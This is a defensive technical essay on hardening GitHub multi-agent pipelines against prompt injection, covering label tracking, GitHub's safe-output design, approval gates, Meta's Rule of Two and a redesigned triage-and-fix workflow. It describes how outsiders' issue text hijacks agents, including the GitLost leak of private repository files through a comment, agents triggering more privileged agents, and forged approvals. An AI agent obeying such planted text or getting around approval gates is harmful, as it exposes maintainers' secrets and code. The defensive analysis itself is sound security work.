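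If delegation can only narrow authority, a triage agent can't delegate a repair that it has no permission to make. This rule would stop the ADK issue-fixing chain if the triage agent had only triage permissions and the fixing agent had to use the token it received. It would also stop a project from deliberately letting a triage agent call a fixing agent with more permissions, unless a maintainer authorised the repair separately.

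### The problem of marking everything as untrusted

A serious practical objection to provenance tracking is that it might soon block nearly all useful work. Strangers write many of a public repository's issues and comments, and they also contribute code, tests and commit messages. If an agent reads any of this and the system then marks all of that agent's output as untrusted, the mark spreads to every agent that reads the output.

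Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated thousands of tasks, without language models, to find out how far better system design could reduce it. Some tool calls introduced a restrictive label, and any agent that received labelled information kept the label. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, because a security policy might block those calls.

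Direct connections between agents reduced the spread, while routing messages through a central coordinator increased it. With five agents and four restricted calls in a 20-call task, the coordinator raised the affected share by about five percentage points over direct connections. Dividing the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also reduced the spread. None of these designs eliminated it, and adding agents can greatly increase the number of connections to monitor.

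The simulated labels represented sensitive information, but untrusted text can spread the same way. If every agent loads an entire GitHub issue thread, the thread is similar to the central coordinator, because each agent receives text it may not need.

Developers can also track information in smaller units. *AgentKernel* (2026) considers a single label for a whole session safe but unusable, because one untrusted web excerpt can make most of the session's memory unavailable, so it labels individual memory items instead. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) points to a related method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer using only those messages.

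Finer tracking creates more opportunities for error. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that an attacker could write text that obscures which source supports an item, so the system might miss an untrusted influence. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a tracking program missed 13 cases and raised 16 false alarms in 400 scenarios. In ten of the misses, the source's influence had become indirect, for example after repeated paraphrasing. This matters particularly for pipelines because triage agents routinely summarise what strangers write. Siu and colleagues consider tracking information through a neural network an unsolved problem.

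Another approach restricts where information can go. *ChainCaps* (2026) attaches a set of permitted destinations to each value, which can only shrink as tools process the value. A project could let text derived from an issue appear in a public comment but keep it out of a release command. This is more flexible than a single trusted or untrusted label, although someone still has to choose the destinations and control every route to them.

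A system can also provide explicit ways to remove a label. In *SafeFlow* (2026), an untrusted label remains until a predefined release rule is satisfied, and a model can't remove it by explaining why an action is safe. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that some benchmark tasks require weaker defences, but its programming language makes developers state where they have weakened them, so reviewers can examine those exceptions.

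Maintainers already review outside code before merging it, so the merge is a natural release point. Treating merged code as trusted would greatly reduce the spread of untrusted labels. But a reviewer who approves a code change may not have considered whether its text could instruct an agent. Li and colleagues traced commit messages into Claude Code's context, where they could have this effect.

The objection is strongest when a project applies the every-source rule to every action, but a project could apply it only to consequential ones, such as starting a job that has access to secrets or publishing a release. In the three-party example, the triage agent could then choose labels from a fixed list, as long as no label starts another workflow, but it still couldn't start the fixing agent. To get a fix, a maintainer could describe the bug to the fixing agent in their own words and withhold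 the original issue. This takes more work than posting a command under the issue, and it protects the project only if the maintainer doesn't copy the outsider's instructions into the new task.

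## Pipeline designs that keep agents apart

Maintainers can get much of this protection without tracking where every piece of text came from. They can arrange GitHub Actions' existing separate jobs, accounts and approval rules so that one agent's text can't start another agent or use its credentials. These arrangements don't reliably prevent prompt injection, so an outsider may still sometimes manipulate the first agent, but they limit what the outsider gains.

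### Agents that propose and jobs that write

A public-facing agent has to read strangers' text, but it doesn't need permission to act on its own conclusions. In the workflows that GitHub Agentic Workflows generates, the agent requests changes and a separate job makes them. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the system's designers split the work this way because they assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has.

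Suppose a maintainer uses the system to triage crash reports. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run:

1. A first job checks whether the event and the account may start the workflow.
2. A second job cleans the issue's text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites.
3. The agent reads the issue with a read-only token. To add a label, it calls a tool that records the request in a file.
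4. After the agent finishes, another model examines the file for leaked secrets and malicious code. The run stops if it finds any.
5. A fixed program checks the requests against the maintainer's limits and carries out those that pass, using a token the agent never had.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) expresses the central requirement as a condition on the agent job's permissions:

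permissions(agent) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅

The agent job must have no write permissions. The jobs may exchange requests only as stored artifacts, which leave a record and carry no credentials.

The maintainer lists the requests an agent is allowed to make, which GitHub calls "safe outputs", in the workflow file. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automating repository maintenance, explains that the system blocks any request that isn't on the list. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent can post one comment per run by default, and a maintainer can restrict the agent to a fixed set of issue types.

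This design separates a manipulated agent from the repository's write permissions. In google/adk-python, it would have put adk-bot's token in a job that the issue-analysis agent could not reach. The main drawback is reduced flexibility. The agent receives confirmation only that its request was recorded, so it can't make a change and respond to the result in the same run. Maintainers must also fit their work into GitHub's request types or write their own jobs, and GitHub warns that custom steps and integrations need separate review.

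The evidence for the design comes mostly from GitHub's own documentation. The specification is a working draft, and GitHub does not yet provide a standard test suite for it. Anyone can confirm that permissions are separated by reading the compiled workflow, but it is much harder to find out how often the later checks catch a harmful request.

### Permitted outputs that start other agents

Some safe outputs let an agent start other agents. A maintainer can allow an agent to dispatch a workflow, open a session with GitHub's Copilot coding agent, or assign an issue to it. The last two require a stored personal access token, according to GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent*. Maintainers should therefore check the list of permitted outputs for those that let one agent start another.

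On GitHub, an agent can start another workflow by dispatching it or by calling it directly as a reusable workflow. A dispatch starts a separate run, which records the account that sent the dispatch, not the one that caused the first run. A direct call keeps both workflows in one run, so the original account remains visible, and a gate in the second workflow can still identify an outsider whose new issue started the run. This works only when the outsider caused the event. If a maintainer starts the run by assigning an outsider's issue to someone, the recorded account is the maintainer's.

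An agent's comments can also start other bots. GitHub scans them for phrases that do this, such as a mention of Copilot, but by default leaves the first ten such phrases unchanged. A maintainer can set the limit to zero. GitHub's description of the scan doesn't mention a project's own slash commands, like the one that started the fixing agent in google/adk-python. Posting with the job token is a better defence against these commands, because GitHub then starts no workflow, whatever the comment contains.

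Another output lets an agent approve a pending workflow run. A public-facing agent should never have this output, because a stranger could then write text that gets the agent to grant an approval meant for a person to give.

The system also restricts the files one agent can leave for another. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the write job by default rejects patches to agent instruction files, dependency lists and hidden top-level folders, including the one that contains workflows. This stops an agent from planting instructions that a later agent would load as trusted. It also blocks routine work such as updating a dependency, unless the maintainer makes an exception or has the system open an issue for review.

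Agents can also keep notes between runs in persistent memory. GitHub divides this memory into separate branches according to how strictly each run limits its sources, so a run that accepts text from strangers can't leave notes in the branch that a more restricted run reads.

### When a permitted comment leaks private data

In 2026 the security company Noma showed that an agent can cause harm through an output its maintainer has approved. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the attack, which Noma named GitLost. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and body and posted a comment. The workflow could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. An outsider's issue led the agent to read a private file and publish its contents in the comment.

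The agent could leak private text by posting a comment, which was part of its job, so it did not need to steal a credential or obtain write access. A check for passwords or malicious code is unlikely to stop ordinary private text. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, describes the agent as a "credentialed actor" that can read repositories the attacker can't.

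Maintainers could have prevented the leak described in The Next Web's *'GitLost'* by letting the agent read only the public repository. The article reports Noma's view that code cannot fix the flaw, which may be true of the model's tendency to follow instructions. A pipeline that separates reading from writing still needs to restrict what the agent reads.

The model that checks outputs provides weaker protection than the fixed limits do. It is also a prompted agent, runs by default on the same engine as the agent it checks, and reads material that the outsider may have influenced, so an injection could work on both. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent could still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. Limiting the agent to choosing from a short list would greatly reduce this risk, although a wrong choice could still mislead a maintainer.

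### One narrow account for each agent

Separate jobs help less if several agents act through the same account. In *Agentic CI/CD Security*, Cohen (2026) recommends treating each agent as a privileged identity with a name, an owner, a documented purpose and limited permissions. He writes for Pillar, which sells products for this problem, but the advice follows ordinary practice for software accounts.

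On GitHub, the most suitable identity for an agent is usually a GitHub App. Its tokens are short-lived, and a project can limit each one to particular permissions and repositories. If one agent misbehaves, maintainers can see which App acted and disable it without stopping the others. Separate Apps also stop a weak agent from using another account's standing to pass a gate. If adk-bot had been an App that wasn't on any list of approved callers, the author-association check should have rejected its comments.

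A filter that rejects bots would not have solved the problem in google/adk-python. A GitHub App acts through an account of type "Bot" whose name ends in "[bot]", but anyone can also register an ordinary account, which GitHub gives the type "User", and let software operate it. The maintainers chose the name adk-bot, but it was an ordinary account, so a filter on either the type or the "[bot]" suffix would have let it through.

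A list of people who may start the powerful agent is safer than a list of rejected accounts, such as adk-bot, because it excludes new accounts by default. Maintainers would have to update the list of rejected accounts for every new agent. The list of permitted people works only if none of them has lent a personal token to an agent.

The main drawback is the administrative work of registering an App for each agent and protecting its private key, which can create new tokens long after the old ones expire. The evidence for this defence comes from the ADK case and GitHub's documented account rules, not from an experiment comparing the two kinds of account.

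### Gates that text cannot satisfy

In both ADK chains, a comment served as approval, so an agent that could write the right comment could approve its own request. A stronger gate requires an action that no public-facing agent can perform.

GitHub environments provide an approval gate. An environment is a named set of secrets and rules that a maintainer attaches to a job. If the rules require a reviewer, the job receives the environment's secrets only after one of the named people approves it. A comment cannot count as this approval, whoever posts it. Software can approve jobs through GitHub's API, however, so a token from a reviewer's account could still defeat the gate. For this reason, no agent's account should be on the list of reviewers.

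A reviewer who approves a run before the agent starts sees only the request and has to guess what the agent will do with it. GitHub lets maintainers attach an environment that requires approval to the jobs that carry out the agent's proposed actions, so the reviewer can inspect the proposal first. The same setting also covers an earlier checking job, so a run may need approval more than once. In its specification, GitHub criticises manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. This is a good reason to reserve it for actions such as publishing a release and to let a fixed program apply routine labels.

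Another option is manual dispatch, where a maintainer opens the project's Actions page, chooses the repair workflow and enters the issue's number. This closes the comment route because the workflow no longer responds to comments. But software can send the same dispatch event if its token has permission, as the stolen token in the gemini-cli attack did. Dispatch stays manual only if no agent's job has a token that can start workflows.

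A signed authorisation could carry a person's decision from one system to another. Google's August 2026 reference design for a customer support agent uses signatures more narrowly. According to Help Net Security, the responsible agent signs each database change, and the database verifies the signature before saving the change. An audit can later detect whether someone has altered the record.

The signature shows which agent requested a refund, but not whether the customer deserved it. In Google's example, a customer with a $149 order asks for $10,000. If the agent were persuaded to sign that request, its signature would still be genuine. A separate program outside the model guards against the excessive refund by enforcing a transaction limit. A pipeline with signed comments would need the same kind of separate check.

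A signature would work as a gate between agents only if a maintainer signed the decision itself. The signature could cover the issue's text, the version of the code and the permitted action, with an expiry time, so that an agent couldn't reuse it for another task. The signing key would have to stay outside every agent's job. Signing decisions is more work than using a protected environment, and it probably makes sense only when the authorisation has to be used outside GitHub.

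Google's published example lets developers try attacks on the design, but Help Net Security reports no success rates. The version for local testing imitates Google's key service with a shared signing key. Any program that can verify a signature with that key can also create one, so this version provides weaker proof of origin than the production design, which keeps each private key inside dedicated hardware.

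### Keeping secrets out of the agent's job

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection acts while they are still valid. In the cloud federation attack, temporary credentials were enough to gain broad access to a Google project. Short lifetimes therefore help most when a credential leaks through a log or is stolen later, and maintainers still have to keep valuable credentials away from the agent.

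Cohen recommends giving agents separate runners and permissions, so that the agents with the most freedom have access to the fewest secrets. An agent that reviews code, for example, doesn't need a deployment key. Microsoft recommends a different key for each workflow and environment, with alerts for unfamiliar network addresses or sudden increases in use. The alerts don't prevent theft. If a key is stolen, having separate keys makes it easier to identify the source and revoke that key without disrupting other workflows.

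The key for the model provider is harder to remove because the agent can't work without the model. GitHub runs the agent in a container and keeps the key in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests to the model. Another program holds the credentials for the agent's tools, and a firewall limits where the agent can connect. A manipulated agent can still use the model at the project's expense, but it can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

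Keeping the key out of the agent's container is much stronger protection than searching the agent's output for secrets, because the agent then has no key to disguise. GitHub also removes known secrets from saved files, but it looks for exact matches, so it would miss a key altered as it was in Microsoft's test.

GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between removing secrets and keeping the agent useful. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and project files, so GitHub gives them access to these on the runner and hides selected folders. Each additional file or permitted website makes the agent more capable but gives a maintainer more to check. An agent that can't reach secrets can still use them indirectly. In the GitLost attack, the agent only had to request a private file through a tool that had access to it.

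GitInject's results support simpler measures, such as not saving the job token to disk, but no comparable test measures GitHub's full arrangement.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Maintainers need a way to notice a dangerous combination before an attacker does. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

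- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the project must have another reliable way to validate them. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers changes to a system.

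Microsoft recommends the rule for pipeline agents. A triage agent could have A and C if it reads strangers' issues and adds labels but has no access to secrets. A release agent could have B and C if it reads only trusted instructions. A security analysis agent could have A and B if it reads strangers' code and private records but can't publish or change anything.

Deciding whether an agent has property A can be difficult. Meta suggests filtering material by its author, and GitHub has a similar filter. In public repositories, it defaults to hiding content unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it. This would remove an outsider's issue but accept adk-bot's comments, because adk-bot was a collaborator. The filter works on content the agent fetches through its GitHub tools, so it may not cover text that the workflow copies directly into the prompt.

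Meta applies the rule to one session, so the rule, like the lethal trifecta, can miss a combination that two agents complete together. Judging by its tools, the pull-request triage agent in google/adk-python had only A and C. The agent it could start would seem to have only B and C if a maintainer treated adk-bot as a trusted source. Maintainers should treat the triage agent's output as untrustworthy input to any agent that receives it.

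Meta does not claim that the rule is sufficient. It notes that a user may approve a warning without reading it, that agents can make harmful mistakes without being attacked, and that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background work. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but argues that developers also need to map how data and actions move through the whole workflow. That criticism is persuasive for pipelines, where the dangerous property may be in a job the agent starts. The rule is still useful for rejecting a bad design quickly.

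### The case for and against relying on human review

Many projects already require a person to approve code before merging it, so an outsider who manipulates an agent can't get its patch released automatically. This requirement was an important barrier in both google/adk-python and the documentation fork that Microsoft found. A reviewer can also notice that a change makes no sense for the project, which a filter for dangerous commands might miss.

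GitHub Agentic Workflows strengthens this barrier by opening an agent's pull requests as drafts, a setting the agent can't override. By default, these pull requests don't start the project's tests. This protects any credentials in the test jobs, but it delays the test results the reviewer needs, and the tests may run the agent's code once someone starts them.

Review can fail if an attacker also controls what the reviewer reads, as in Lisichkin's scenario of a falsified review. Review also does not protect a credential that an agent has already leaked.

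Lisichkin's staged test doesn't show how often a real reviewer would believe the false trail. Google is right that the attack depends on deceiving someone, but that doesn't make the deception unlikely. Reviewers on a project with hundreds of similar agent pull requests have a strong incentive to trust the summary.

Maintainers can make review more reliable by limiting what agents can forge. An agent that has no token for issues can't rewrite a maintainer's comment. GitHub recommends that automated reviewers only comment, and a setting can prevent them from approving changes. Maintainers can also require a person's approval and turn off the option that lets GitHub's automation account approve pull requests. These measures would have blocked the forged approval in the ADK scenario.

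The reviewer still has to examine the code. An agent's summary can help them find the relevant lines, but it shouldn't count as a second opinion if the same outsider could have influenced both the patch and the review. For a change to authentication or release code, a reviewer who starts from the code and the original test results has much better evidence than one who starts from the agent's conclusion.

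### A triage-and-fix pipeline, redesigned

Consider a project that wants one agent to sort public bug reports and another to write repairs. A safer version could work as follows:

1. When an outsider opens an issue, the triage agent reads it with access to that repository only. It has no shell or secrets, and a separate program holds its model key. It returns a label from a fixed list and, if relevant, the number of a duplicate issue.
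2. A job without a model checks the two values and applies them with the job token. It publishes none of the agent's own text and can't dispatch workflows.
3. A maintainer who wants a repair starts the fixing workflow by hand. They describe the bug in their own words and include only the parts of the report that the agent needs. The workflow uses this saved description, so the outsider can't change the task by editing the issue later.
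4. The fixing agent works on a fresh runner with no secrets and a short list of permitted websites. It can edit its copy of the code and run tests, but it can only return a patch.
5. Another fixed job uses an App created for this purpose to open a draft pull request. It refuses changes to workflows, dependencies and agent instructions.
6. A maintainer reviews the code and merges it. Automated approvals don't count.
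7. The release workflow has its own environment and required reviewer. It doesn't restore files from caches that the agents' jobs can write to.

The table follows an outsider who tries to use a bug report to publish malicious code.

| What the outsider attempts | What stops it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the triage agent | Nothing reliable | A wrong label or a false claim that the issue is a duplicate |
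| Steal a credential from the triage job | No secrets within the agent's reach | Wasted model usage |
| Make the triage agent start the fixing agent | Fixed answers, the job token and manual dispatch | A maintainer starts a repair because of a misleading label |
| Manipulate the fixing agent | Nothing reliable, although the maintainer's description reduces its exposure to the outsider's text | A malicious patch |
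| Change a workflow or plant instructions for another agent | The write job's list of protected files | A malicious change to ordinary source code |
| Forge an approval | No comment-editing token in the agents' jobs, and a rule requiring human approval | A reviewer misses a flaw in the code |
| Publish a release directly | Separate publishing credentials and a required reviewer | The reviewer approves a release that contains the missed flaw |

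This pipeline takes more effort to run than google/adk-python's did. A maintainer has to read a stranger's bug report before it can lead to a repair, and the project has several more jobs and an App to maintain. Dependency updates need a separate process because the fixing agent can't make them.

A small project could reasonably remove the manual step between the agents. The fixing agent has no secrets and can produce only a draft pull request, so an outsider who started it would mostly waste model usage and reviewers' time. A cap on daily runs would limit the waste. The manual step matters much more if the fixing job needs a credential, for example to test a repair against a private service.
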